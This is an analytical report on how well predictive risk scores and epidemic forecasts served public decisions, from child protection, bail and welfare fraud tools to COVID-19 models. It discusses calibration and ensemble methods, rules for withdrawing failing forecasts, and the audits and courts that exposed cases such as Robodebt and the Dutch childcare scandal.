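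### Two trials in child protection

Child protection workers have to decide within minutes whether a phone call about a family justifies a visit. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial covering 4,681 children in a Colorado county, where teams of about five people investigate roughly 30% of the reports they receive. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the teams could consult a score for a randomly chosen set of families.

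The score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years, with an AUC of 0.76. Most of its predictive power comes from the family's past contact with child protection. It doesn't use the new allegation, which the workers hear in full. Workers could ignore the score, but their notes show they looked at it in at least 73% of cases.

Grimon and Mills used hospital records from across the state to measure harm. This avoids the selective labels problem, because hospitals record an injured child whether or not anyone investigated the family. The table shows the average number of visits per 100 children who had no score available, and how the average differed for children who had one. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large if the score had no effect.

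| Type of hospital visit | Visits per 100 children, no score | Change with score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent or emergency | 54.3 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency room visit | 13.7 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Drugs or alcohol | 7.9 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 1.2 | −16% | 0.59 |

All six rates fell, but none of the changes meets the usual standard of p below 0.05. When the six measures are combined into one index of harm, the improvement just meets that standard (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the measures in advance but not the method of combining them, so this evidence is encouraging but inconclusive. The share of children with the most extreme harm also fell, from 1.5% to about 0.6%. The researchers had not planned that test in advance, and the percentages work out to only about 35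 children in one half of the trial and 15 in the other.

For 11% of the children assigned to have a score, workers tried to see it but a technical fault prevented them. These children fared about as well as those in the comparison group, which supports the case that seeing the score had a real effect.

With the score, investigations shifted towards children who later went to hospital and away from children in better health. The total number of investigations stayed the same, and so did the rate among high scorers. Many of the high scorers' families already had open cases, so another visit might have added little. The teams' notes suggest that the score summarised the family's history, which left workers more time to discuss the new allegation and what had changed. Most of the gains came in complicated cases.

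The trial's findings on race are less certain. Among children with below-average scores, Black children were 60 percentage points more likely than others to be investigated when workers did not have the score, and the gap almost vanished when they did. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also shrank by 50% to 80%, although chance could explain these changes. An earlier version of the paper reported that the changes were highly significant, but Grimon and Mills traced that result to an error in how they had used their statistical software.

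A second trial, in Northampton County, also found benefits, but through a different mechanism. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. When supervisors had the score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, while little changed for lower-risk children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

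Fewer reports are weaker evidence that children are safer than fewer hospital visits are. Reports could fall partly because children in foster care have left the home that prompted the first report. Grimon and Mills also found that in Colorado, reports by police fell and reports by schools rose slightly, though neither change was statistically significant. This pattern suggests that reports depend heavily on who is watching a family.

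These trials are still better evidence for using a score than the bail trials are, probably because a well-chosen visit can protect a child, whereas bail seems to have changed few defendants' behaviour.

### When officials override a score

Officials often disagree with a score, but counting the disagreements doesn't show whether they ignore it, because some would have decided against the recommendation without seeing it. In the bail trials, researchers calculated the PSA's recommendation even for cases where the judge did not receive it, which allows a comparison of how often judges disagreed with it when they saw it and when they didn't. The percentages below come from the counts and shares in Ben-Michael and colleagues and Imai and colleagues.

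| Recommendation and the judge's decision | Judge had not seen the PSA | Judge had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County: PSA recommended bail, judge released without it | 57% | 48% |
| Dane County: PSA recommended release, judge required bail | 15% | 11% |
| Utah: PSA recommended release, judge required bail | 80% | 72% |
| Utah: PSA recommended something stricter, judge released | 15% | 16% |

Seeing the PSA moved decisions by no more than nine percentage points in any row. In Utah, judges still required bail in almost three-quarters of the cases in which the tool advised release. Local habits evidently mattered far more than the score. New York City's judges also do not follow the recommendations of the city's own release assessment, and their departures from it differ by race, according to Shang (2025), in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*

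Overrides can improve or worsen decisions. In Dane County, the judge often refused to follow the PSA, which probably prevented a good deal of unnecessary bail, since the tool alone was harsher than the judge. But having the score did not make the judge better at choosing when to disagree with it.

Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if a Colorado county had required an investigation whenever the algorithm's score passed a certain level, or had let the algorithm decide alone. Workers who could consult the score and overrule it probably did better than either alternative on both children's safety and equal treatment. These are statistical estimates because the law did not allow the researchers to test an algorithm acting alone. Grimon and Mills also cite studies from other settings in which overrides made decisions worse or reinforced existing biases.

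The researchers think the difference arose because the Colorado workers had information the score left out and knew what it left out. For example, a worker who hears a clear allegation of sexual abuse has to investigate even if the family has no history and the score is 1. If the worker knows that the score reflects only the family's past, they can see why it is low. The county also trained staff with examples before the trial and had teams decide together, which may have helped.

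### How governments and hospitals used epidemic models

Researchers cannot randomly assign pandemic forecasts to ministers, so the evidence comes from official reports and testimony. *Chapter 5* of the UK's technical report on the pandemic describes how modellers first combined sparse and messy data to judge what COVID-19 might do when it reached the country. They later produced scenarios for different policies, and their work influenced the plan for leaving lockdown in spring 2021. This shows that officials used the models, but not that the models improved their decisions.

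The government's secrecy seems to have made the models less useful. Graham Medley chaired SPI-M-O, the group of modellers that advised the government through its scientific advisory committee. According to openDemocracy, he said in evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the government did not tell the group what policies it was considering or what outcome it would count as a success. "We cannot make a policy-neutral model," he wrote. The number of infections next month depends on whether schools and shops stay open, so modellers who do not know the options have to guess which ones to compare. Medley was defending his own group's work, but the same problem affects any projection that depends on policy.

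The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard 166 witnesses on how the UK's governments made their decisions. Its *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* says that all four governments failed to appreciate the scale of the threat. Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes* (2025), a barristers' summary of the report, says that delays in imposing the first lockdown led to about 23,000 avoidable deaths in the first wave.

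The figure of 23,000 is an estimate. Like any scenario, it relies on assumptions, in this case about how quickly infections would have fallen if Britain had locked down sooner. It also doesn't show whether more accurate forecasts would have led to earlier action, because ministers can receive a good warning and still wait.

There is even less evidence on whether forecasts improve hospitals' decisions. Evaluations of the forecast hubs measure accuracy, and do not compare hospitals that acted on the forecasts with hospitals that didn't. An accurate forecast helps a hospital only if it changes a decision. Suppose that opening an extra ward costs £100,000 and being caught without one during a surge would cost £400,000. The hospital should open the ward if the chance of a surge is above 25%. A forecast that raises the chance from 20% to 30% would therefore change the decision, but one that raises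 it from 5% to 20% would not, even if it were correct.

A health service could test this by giving local forecasts to a random half of its hospitals one winter and to the rest the next. It could then compare cancelled operations, staff costs and patients left waiting for a bed.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast can turn out wrong because officials acted on it. Suppose a model projects 1,000 deaths a day by next month, ministers impose a lockdown because of it, and deaths peak at 300 a day. The model may have been right about what would have happened without a lockdown, or it may have been badly wrong, if deaths would have peaked at 400 a day without one. It is impossible to tell which from the observed peak alone.

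The same thing happens with scores for individuals. Let *p* be a group's risk if nobody helps, *a* the share of the group whom officials help, and *e* the share of bad outcomes that the help prevents. If officials choose whom to help within the group without regard to risk, the rate that an evaluator later observes is

$$\text{observed rate} = p\,(1 - a\,e)$$

If a group of children has a 50% risk of serious harm without help, workers help 80% of them, and help prevents half of the harm, the observed rate of harm is 30%. The score then appears to have overstated the risk by 20 points. If an agency retrained the tool on these records, the tool would give similar children lower risk scores, and the agency might then withdraw the help that had reduced the harm.

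Officials can also make a score look more accurate than it is by acting on it. The Colorado tool predicts foster care placement, and a high score could persuade officials to place a child who would otherwise have stayed at home, which would then count as a correct prediction. Supervisors in Northampton did place more of the highest-risk children when they could see a score, so an evaluator who judged a tool by placements alone could mistake its influence for accuracy.

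Withholding the forecast from a random group solves both problems. Grimon and Mills compared the Colorado scores with the hospital records of children whose scores the workers never saw, and found that harm rose steadily with the score. Nobody had acted on those scores, so the comparison fairly tests how well the tool ranks children by risk.

Without such a group, evaluators can compare similar people whom officials treated differently, but only if they know everything that influenced the decision. The Utah researchers obtained the files that judges had seen, including the arresting officers' written statements, and used a language model to turn the text into variables they could adjust for. This approach is plausible in Utah because judges there decide from written files. It would be much harder in a courtroom, where a judge also sees the defendant and hears the lawyers.

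Evaluators of national forecasts usually have no comparison group, so they have to separate the forecast from its policy assumptions, as the OBR did for welfare spending and Howerton and colleagues did for the US COVID-19 scenarios. This separation matters less for short-range forecasts of deaths, because most people who will die in the next two weeks are already infected and a new lockdown cannot save many of them. A lockdown can do much more to change outcomes several months ahead, and ministers need projections over that period when they decide whether to impose one.

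## Which methods keep a forecast's probabilities accurate?

An agency can often correct a forecast's probabilities without rebuilding the model. Simple corrections work well when a score ranks people sensibly but its probabilities are all too high or all too low. For epidemics, adjusting a forecast's intervals based on its recent errors means that, on average, they contain the actual outcome about as often as they should, but not in the weeks when an outbreak suddenly grows. So an agency also needs a rule for withdrawing a forecast that keeps failing.

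### Correcting for a different base rate

A model learns from its training files how common an outcome is. If the outcome is rarer among the people the model later scores, its probabilities will be too high. The correction uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 7% is odds of 0.07 ÷ 0.93, or about 0.075.

The odds a model gives for one person combine the odds in the training files with the evidence about that person. An analyst can take out the training odds and put in the real ones:

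$$\text{corrected odds} = \text{score odds} \times \frac{\text{real-world odds}}{\text{training odds}}$$

Smart Check, Amsterdam's abandoned welfare fraud model, provides a worked example. Its threshold was 0.56. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, about half of its training files were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of applicants. Those shares are odds of about 1 and 0.075. A score of 0.56 is odds of 1.27, which the correction multiplies by 0.075 and divides by 1 to give about 0.096. An applicant exactly at the threshold therefore had roughly a 9% chance of needing an investigation. For a true 50% chance, the score would have had to be about 0.93.

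The 7% is only a stand-in for the true rate, because caseworkers flag some sound applications and miss some faulty ones. The table repeats the calculation with 3%, the rate Amsterdam's advisory council gave for fraud, and with 12%, close to what Rotterdam found when it reviewed people at random.

| Assumed real rate | What a score of 0.56 means | Score needed for a true 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
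| 3% | 4% | 0.97 |
| 7% | 9% | 0.93 |
| 12% | 15% | 0.88 |

A threshold of 9% can still be reasonable, but only if missing a faulty application is about ten times as bad as investigating a sound one. An official who believed the score meant 56% would not have considered whether that was true.

The formula assumes that only the base rate differs between the training files and new applications. Faulty applications must resemble the faulty training files, and sound applications the sound ones. The second condition probably did not hold in Amsterdam, because someone had already found the training files suspicious, including those that proved sound. Ordinary sound applications would then rarely score as high as the 0.56 threshold, and an application at the threshold would have more than a 9% chance of being faulty. Amsterdam also reweighted its files to reduce bias, which can change the training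 odds, so an analyst would have to use the reweighted odds in the formula.

The correction changes every score but leaves the order of applicants the same, so it can't help a group that the model wrongly ranks too high.

### Recalibrating on local outcomes

Recalibration goes further, because it uses the actual outcomes of local people to adjust the probabilities. OxRec, the Swedish-built tool that underestimated violent reoffending in England, calculates a person's risk as

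$$\text{risk} = 1 - S^{\,e^{bz}}$$

Here *z* adds up the person's risk factors, each multiplied by its weight. *S* is the share of people with a *z* of 0 who do not reoffend violently in the period, and *b* sets how much differences in *z* matter. Beaudry and colleagues had planned to re-estimate the weight of each risk factor only if simpler changes failed. Changing *S* and *b* was enough. For reoffending within one year, *S* fell from 0.80 to 0.46 and *b* from 1 to 0.67. The published formulas give these risks for three example people:

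| Person's *z* | One-year risk, Swedish version | One-year risk, English version |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 8% | 32% |
| 0 | 20% | 54% |
| 1 | 46% | 78% |

If a service gave extra support to everyone with a forecast probability above 30%, one of these people would have received it before the update and all three after it. The update kept people in the same order, so it could not affect how well the tool ranked them.

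The paper's measures of the original error are not quite consistent. It reports that actual reoffending was around 20% higher than predicted, apparently meaning percentage points, and two to three times the predicted risk. It also reports what it defines as the ratio of observed to predicted reoffending, which was 1.72 at one year and 1.73 at two years. A ratio of 1.72 would mean that the tool predicted about 18% when 31% reoffended, a gap of 13 points. On any of these measures, the original probabilities were far too low. After the update, predicted and actual rates matched overall, although the tool still slightly overestimated the lowest risks and underestimated the highest.

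Beaudry and colleagues tested the updated OxRec on the same 1,770 people they had used to update it. They changed only two numbers for each follow-up period, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance, but a later group would be a better test. They also fitted OxRec to an outcome that included police suspicions, so its probabilities would be too high for a service that counted only convictions.

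Recalibration needs fairly little data. The guidelines that Beaudry and colleagues followed recommend at least 100 people with the outcome for a validation study, and their study had 550 within one year. It is harder to find enough cases of rare crimes, and the Ministry of Justice's test of its tool for contact sexual offences had only 128 reoffenders.

### Adjusting intervals with recent errors

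Epidemic forecasters get new outcomes every week, so they can keep correcting their intervals. Conformal prediction methods use a model's past errors to set the width of its intervals. *Predicting Emergency Department Patient Arrivals at Hospitals Using Machine Learning Techniques* set a margin wide enough to cover 90% of the errors from the last 14 days of its training data. The resulting intervals averaged 15.5 patients wide and contained 91.4% of later outcomes.

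A related method moves each quantile a little after every outcome. Let α be the quantile's level, such as 0.975 for the top of a 95% interval, and θ the number added to the model's forecast of it. After week *t*, the method sets

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,(c_t - \alpha)$$

where *c* is 1 if the outcome was at or below the adjusted quantile and 0 if it was above, and η is the step size. With a step of 40 admissions, the top of the interval rises by 39 after each miss and falls by 1 after each hit. It settles only when there is one miss for every 39 hits, which is the intended 2.5%.

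Forecast hubs ask for 23 quantiles, and adjusting each one separately can put them in an impossible order, such as the 60% quantile below the 50% one. Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting*, found that this happened in 87% of weeks on average when they applied the simple rule to forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. Their method sorts the quantiles before publication and keeps a running record of the unsorted adjustments. Sorting without that record can make the coverage inaccurate.

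Ding and colleagues corrected past forecasts that 15 teams had made for 50 states, using only results from earlier weeks to adjust each one. Calibration improved for every team at one to four weeks ahead, and most teams ended up close to perfectly calibrated. The quantile loss, which is equivalent to the weighted interval score (WIS), barely changed and often improved slightly.

The method guarantees coverage only on average over the long run. Over 104 weeks, a 95% interval can miss five times and still have the right coverage, even if all five misses come in the same surge. Suppose the top of a model's interval is too low by 100, 200 and 400 admissions in three successive weeks. With a step of 40 and no earlier adjustment, the method adds nothing in the first week, 39 in the second and 78 in the third, so it misses every time. It then needs 117 weeks without a miss to undo the increases.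 A larger step would catch up faster but make the intervals fluctuate more afterwards. Ding and colleagues set the step from the size of recent errors, which helps only after large errors have appeared. The method also adjusts later for longer forecasts, because a four-week forecast can't be scored until four weeks have passed.

Adjusting forecasts based on past errors can also make them worse if the adjustment combines different phases of an epidemic. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* (Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld, 2022) describes a method that adjusts flu forecasts according to where past outcomes fell within the forecast range. If 20% of outcomes fell in the top part of the range, where a model had put only 10% of its probability, the method roughly doubles the probability there. But some models react too slowly throughout a season, so outcomes fall near the top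 of the range while flu is rising and near the bottom while it is falling. Pooling the two phases would widen the range on both sides, when the forecasts should move up in one phase and down in the other.

Rumack and colleagues recalibrated each forecast using results from within three weeks of the same date in other winters. Across 27 models and nine seasons, this improved accuracy on average by about as much as forecasting one week less far ahead. A combined forecast, which was already more accurate, improved by about as much as forecasting two days less far ahead. Combining the models first and then recalibrating worked better than the reverse.

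These gains are probably a little optimistic, because the test corrected each winter's forecasts using results from later winters as well as earlier ones, a mild form of leakage. The method also depends on flu following a similar seasonal pattern each year, so it would have had no comparable dates to use for COVID-19 in 2020.

The same limit appears in electricity price forecasts, which can be checked against many more outcomes. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) adjusted one model's 90% intervals for British prices throughout 2025, after which their overall coverage was exactly 90%. But in the 123 hours when the price exceeded £150 per megawatt-hour, coverage rose only from 51% to 55%, and in the 52 hours above £200, it rose from 12% to 19%. The adjustment relied on past errors, which didn't help predict when the next spike would come. Two other forecasting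 methods covered many more of the expensive hours, so the low coverage was partly due to the model being adjusted.

Changing the model is therefore a more promising way to handle turning points than changing its intervals. *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025) added information about how epidemics peak to three standard statistical models, which otherwise tend to extend the latest trend. This substantially improved their forecasts of US COVID-19 hospital admissions across six waves from 2020 to 2023. The method was tested on past data and still needs a live test.

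### Choosing weights when combining models

A hub that combines models has to decide how much weight to give each one. The US COVID-19 hub first averaged its teams' forecasts, then switched to the median in July 2020. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) found that the two methods usually scored about the same, but the average sometimes failed badly because of one team's extreme forecast. In February 2021, for instance, a spike in Ohio's reported deaths affected some models' forecasts. Officials later spread those deaths over earlier weeks.

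Ray and colleagues also tested weights based on past accuracy. A model's weight depended on *r*, its relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks:

$$w_m = \frac{e^{-\theta r_m}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta r_j}}$$

In this formula θ sets how strongly the hub favours models with good scores, and each week the researchers picked the value that would have worked best recently. If three models have relative WIS of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, each gets a third of the weight when θ is 0, but they get 64%, 26% and 10% when θ is 3. A weighted median is the value at which the models' combined weight reaches half, so when θ is 3 the forecast depends almost entirely on the best model.

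The researchers fixed their methods in May 2021 and then tested them on new forecasts until March 2022. Weighting improved the forecasts of deaths but made the forecasts of cases worse. A few teams were reliably good at forecasting deaths, probably because recent cases gave them an early signal, but the best model for cases kept changing. In July 2021, a model called Karlen-pypm had by far the best score because it was the only one to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave. Once those results came in, the hub's formula gave the model more weight, just as it began to overshoot the peak, and within weeks it had the worst score. Much the same happened with another model in the Omicron wave.

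Capping each model's weight at about 30% greatly reduced the damage to case forecasts, mainly near the peaks. It made little difference to death forecasts, in which usually no model had that much weight. The hub adopted the cap in January 2022, although the researchers had chosen it after seeing the results. In Europe, weighting made forecasts of both cases and deaths worse than the plain median. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so choosing the ten best often left a country with very few forecasts.

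Weights worked better for seasonal flu, which has a longer record. In 2017–18, four teams combined 21 models using weights based on several past seasons. According to *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts* (2019), on average this forecast beat each of the 21 models and also CDC's simple average of every model in its challenge. An agency should therefore start with an unweighted median and add capped weights only when the same models have performed steadily over several waves or seasons.

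England's health security agency still combined its models without weights in the winter of 2024–25. Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, explain that it is hard to know at the time which models should get more weight. They reran the winter with every set of three models. The agency's live flu forecast was 47% better than the average set at predicting the number of admissions, but 22% worse at predicting whether admissions would rise, fall or stay stable. A hospital manager and a national official might therefore want different combinations of models. The comparison is a little unfair to the live forecast, because some of the models did not exist when the winter began.

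### When to withdraw a forecast

A stop rule states in advance how badly a forecast must perform before the agency stops publishing it. Without one, officials have to make that decision in the middle of a surge, when demand for forecasts is greatest. CDC withdrew its COVID-19 case forecasts 13 months after their coverage first fell sharply.

A rule based on coverage has to allow for chance misses, because even a perfect 95% interval misses one time in 20. The table compares two possible rules for a weekly forecast for one place, assuming that misses are independent from week to week.

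| Rule | Chance of stopping a sound forecast | Chance of stopping one with 70% coverage | Chance of stopping one with 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 misses in 4 weeks | 1.4% | 35% | 69% |
| 4 misses in 20 weeks | 1.6% | 89% | 99.9% |

An agency could use both rules, since the four-week rule can catch a serious failure while a wave is still growing and the 20-week rule catches milder failures that the four-week rule would often fail to detect. There would be some false alarms, because a sound forecast checked in 13 separate four-week blocks has about a 17% chance of breaking the four-week rule at least once a year. Pooling 50 states gives more data each week, but a single surge can make the forecasts for most states miss together, so those misses may amount to a single mistake.

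If a state's coverage stayed below 50% for a month after the collapse of November 2020, the four-week rule would probably have stopped its case forecast before the end of the year.

The other test is whether the forecast beats its baseline, measured by a relative WIS below 1 over, say, the latest 12 weeks. In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in the first winter and 12 of 18 in the second. The agency should apply both tests, because a forecast with very wide intervals can pass on coverage but lose to the baseline, while an overconfident one can do the opposite.

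Teams should keep submitting forecasts after the agency stops publishing them, so that it can see when their accuracy recovers. The agency can publish the baseline in the meantime. It should also decide in advance how many good weeks a forecast needs before it is published again. Otherwise a model could return during each lull and fail again in the next surge.

A tool that scores people needs a slower rule, based on the gap between predicted and actual rates in each risk band. If the outcome is reoffending within two years, the agency must wait at least two years after the first wrong score for evidence of the error. A shorter follow-up, such as six months, would give an earlier warning, but the agency would need the tool's predicted reoffending rate for that period.

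### What no adjustment can repair

None of these corrections adds information about individuals. Base-rate correction and OxRec's update don't change the order of the scores, so a tool that ranked people poorly still does, even if its probabilities become more accurate.

Combining models cannot remove an error they all share. As a partial remedy, Dudley and Eisenberg suggest grouping similar models and combining each group first, so that ten versions of one idea do not outweigh two different ideas. This helps only if at least one group gets the direction right.

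Wrong labels are harder to notice because, like biased arrest records, they can make a bad tool look well calibrated. Suppose caseworkers label 60 of 100 files as worth investigating, but only 40 contain a real fault. Recalibrating on those labels gives an average probability of 60%, which matches the records but overstates the real rate by half. Labelling more files the same way would make the agency more confident in the wrong figure. To find the error, it would have to check a random sample of files against a stricter definition of a fault.

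Methods that learn from past errors fail when a shock is unprecedented. Standard conformal prediction needs at least 19 past errors to give a finite 95% interval and 9,999 for a 99.99% one. With fewer, the interval is infinitely wide, which is valid but useless for planning. In *Extreme conformal prediction*, the standard method gave infinitely wide intervals at the two highest confidence levels tested, while a modified method gave finite intervals with better coverage. The modified method still has to estimate the size of future extremes from past ones. Before late 2021, the errors of COVID-19 case forecasts came from waves much smaller than Omicron.

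## Which accountability arrangements exposed bad forecasts?

A rule for withdrawing a failing forecast works only if someone has to check the forecast and the agency has to act on the result. Where a law required yearly checks, evaluators found some serious errors within a year or two. Elsewhere, schemes ran for three to seven years until a court, a regulator or an auditor intervened. In two of the worst cases, officials had received clear warnings years earlier.

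| Case | Prediction or fixed rule? | In use from | Check that came before the change | Time until that check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBR's assumption about energy prices and inflation | Prediction | March 2022 | OBR's yearly evaluation, October 2023 | 19 months |
| Item weights in PATTERN, the US prison risk tool | Prediction | January 2020 | Yearly review, early 2021 | About 1 year |
| Rotterdam's welfare model | Prediction | 2017 | City audit office, April 2021 | About 4 years |
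| Robodebt, Australia | Fixed rule | July 2016 | Federal Court case, November 2019 | 3 years 4 months |
| SyRI, Netherlands | Unclear, because the model was secret | 2014 | District court, February 2020 | About 6 years |
| Dutch childcare benefit risk model | Prediction | 2013 | Data protection regulator, July 2020 | About 7 years |

The comparison flatters the yearly reviews a little, because a case usually reaches court only after other checks have failed.

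### Laws that require a yearly check

In the UK, the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* requires the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) to publish forecasts at least twice each financial year and to assess the accuracy of its earlier ones at least once. Although the OBR evaluates itself, it has published unfavourable results. Its 2026 evaluation compares its forecasts of economic growth in 2024 with the average of other forecasters. Two years ahead, the OBR predicted 1.8% and the others 1.0%, and the economy grew by 1.1%. One year ahead, the OBR was closer.

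The duty also leads to changes in the models. In its November 2025 forecast, the OBR lowered its assumptions about how much people drink and smoke because it had been overestimating revenue from alcohol and tobacco taxes. It also assumed that people who roll their own cigarettes respond more strongly to price rises. Nobody can yet tell whether these changes improved the forecast.

Errors can take more than a year to come to light even when a body must evaluate its forecasts every year. The OBR had to wait for official figures before evaluating its forecasts for 2024–25, and did so in June 2026. That was more than a year after the financial year ended and over three years after it made the March 2023 forecast.

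The duty also did not cover the information that the Treasury gives the OBR. In July 2024, soon after a change of government, the OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, opened a separate inquiry into whether the Treasury had told it enough about departmental spending before the March budget. The OBR published the results in its *Review of the March 2024 forecast for departmental expenditure limits* (2024). According to a news report (Martinez 2024, *OBR*), the Treasury had not disclosed £9.5 billion of spending pressures. Had the OBR known about them, it would very likely have dropped its assumption that departments would underspend by £2.9 billion.

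According to The Independent, Hughes said the spending forecast would have been "materially higher", but that nobody could know by how much. The yearly evaluation would eventually have shown that departments spent more than forecast, but not that the Treasury already knew about the pressures. In a letter to Hughes, the Treasury (2024) promised a rule requiring it to give the OBR its own assessment of these pressures for the current and following years, and allowing the OBR to question it. The episode took seven months, but might have taken much longer if the government had not changed.

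In the US, the First Step Act of 2018 requires the Department of Justice to review and validate PATTERN, its prison risk tool, every year and publish the results. The first review after the tool came into use found scoring errors that led to a rebuilt version in April 2022. Three reviews later, the National Institute of Justice was still reporting racial disparities in the tool's predictions. The Act requires reviewers to look for such disparities but lets the Attorney General decide which revisions are appropriate, so reviews can report the same problem every year without anyone being required to fix it.

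These reviews are also slow. The one published in August 2024 covered people who had left prison by September 2019, because the reviewers followed them for three years and then needed almost two more to report.

### Registers and records requests

A public register lets people find out that a tool exists, which they need to know before they can check it. The Dutch government's algorithm register is one of the most developed, but even a long entry can leave out whether the tool works. The Municipality of Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check, its abandoned welfare fraud model, lists the data the model used, the officials who reviewed its flags and four kinds of risk assessment. It doesn't include a hit rate, a false positive rate or results from the live pilot, or explain why the city dropped the model. The start date is blank, and the text still describes the 2023 pilot in the present tense.

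Each agency writes its own entry, and readers cannot check it, so nobody relying on Rotterdam's entry could have known it was wrong about age.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard asks public bodies to publish a record of each tool that influences decisions about the public. The government made it compulsory for central departments in 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that they had published only 33 records by January 2025. The template asks about a model's performance, but the department chooses the measure, so it could report the AUC and leave out how many people the model wrongly flagged.

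Records requests can uncover information that agencies have not published. For its report *UK*, the civil liberties group Statewatch used them to find out how often prison and probation staff in England and Wales use OASys, their assessment system. Staff completed 9,420 assessments in one week of January 2025, and the database held more than seven million risk scores.

Statewatch also drew on an official study, which found that the scores ranked white offenders more accurately than Black, Asian and mixed-race offenders, and that actual reoffending was significantly below the predicted rate. Statewatch describes OASys as machine learning that adapts to new data, but this is misleading for its main reoffending score, OGRS3, which is a fixed formula.

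Several prisoners told Statewatch that assessors had recorded false information about them, such as gang membership or more serious offences than they had committed, and that they had struggled to get it corrected. In a validation study, these mistakes would slightly lower the tool's average accuracy, but the study would not show whose records were wrong.

Records requests are also limited to documents that already exist. The Public Law Project could obtain the DWP's fairness analysis of its model for universal credit advances because the DWP had done one. If an agency has never compared its model with random selection, a request cannot show how the two compare.

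### Courts and inquiries came late

Robodebt applied a fixed rule and made no predictions. From July 2016, Australia's welfare agency compared people's annual income in tax office records with the fortnightly income they had reported while on benefits. If the two didn't match and the person didn't provide payslips, the agency divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as their actual income in every fortnight.

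Benefits depend on what someone earns in each fortnight, so averaging annual income across fortnights went wrong for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. The rule would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and concealed A$13,000.

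In November 2019, in a case brought by one recipient, the government conceded that a debt calculated this way was not lawful. It promised refunds in May 2020. The government had raised unlawful debts of about A$1.76 billion against some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court judgment that approved a settlement in 2021.

The Australian government could have learned much earlier that Robodebt's use of averaged income to calculate welfare debts was unlawful. A royal commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled against several of the debts. The agency did not appeal, so the rulings stayed unpublished and were not binding in other cases. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated that year and recommended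 clearer letters and better support, but did not find the scheme unlawful.

SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined records from different Dutch agencies, such as those on tax, benefits, housing and debts, to flag people for possible fraud investigation, mostly in poorer neighbourhoods. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life because the system was not transparent enough for anyone to check. The government did not appeal.

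It is unclear whether SyRI made predictions. The state told the court that SyRI used a simple decision tree and did not learn from data, but the court could not verify this because the state had not disclosed the indicators. For the same reason, nobody outside the government knows how many people SyRI wrongly flagged. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2019 that SyRI's projects had not uncovered any new fraud. The court stopped SyRI without knowing its error rate, because the lack of any means to check the system was part of the violation.

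In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority combined a prediction with a fixed rule, and the rule caused most of the harm. The authority reclaimed a whole year's benefit from parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. A parent who had received €12,000 and could not document €300 of that share might have to repay all €12,000.

From 2013, a model that learned from past cases also scored applications, and officials checked the ones with the highest scores. The model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. In July 2020, the data protection regulator found the authority's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. That December, a parliamentary inquiry called the parents' treatment an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned a month later. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

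Here too, there was an early warning. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's harsh treatment of 232 families. The courts were not a reliable check either. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. Testing the model's accuracy would not have exposed the problem with this rule, because a family would have faced a ruinous bill even if the model was right that a parent's paperwork was incomplete.

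### Auditors, regulators and researchers with data

Auditors can demand documents that journalists and claimants cannot get. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that public bodies were using and found that six did not meet its basic requirements. The topics in its framework include who is responsible for the algorithm, how well the agency protects the data and whether anyone has tested for bias.

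Meeting such requirements doesn't prove that a model works. Amsterdam used the Court of Audit's framework for Smart Check, along with privacy and human rights assessments, staff training and instructions to guard against trusting the model too much. The model still did no better than caseworkers in the pilot. Process audits can catch agencies that have never compared a model with older methods, as the audit office found in Rotterdam, but checking a forecast's accuracy requires comparing it with outcomes.

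Researchers have exposed bad forecasts fastest where the data were already open. Bracher and Funk needed no legal power to get the data for their re-analysis of Google's COVID-19 forecasts, and they published their findings the year after Google's test appeared.

Welfare and criminal records are too sensitive to publish in this way. Outsiders could audit Smart Check mainly because Amsterdam cooperated, and an agency with more to hide would have less reason to cooperate.

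### The rules in force in late 2026

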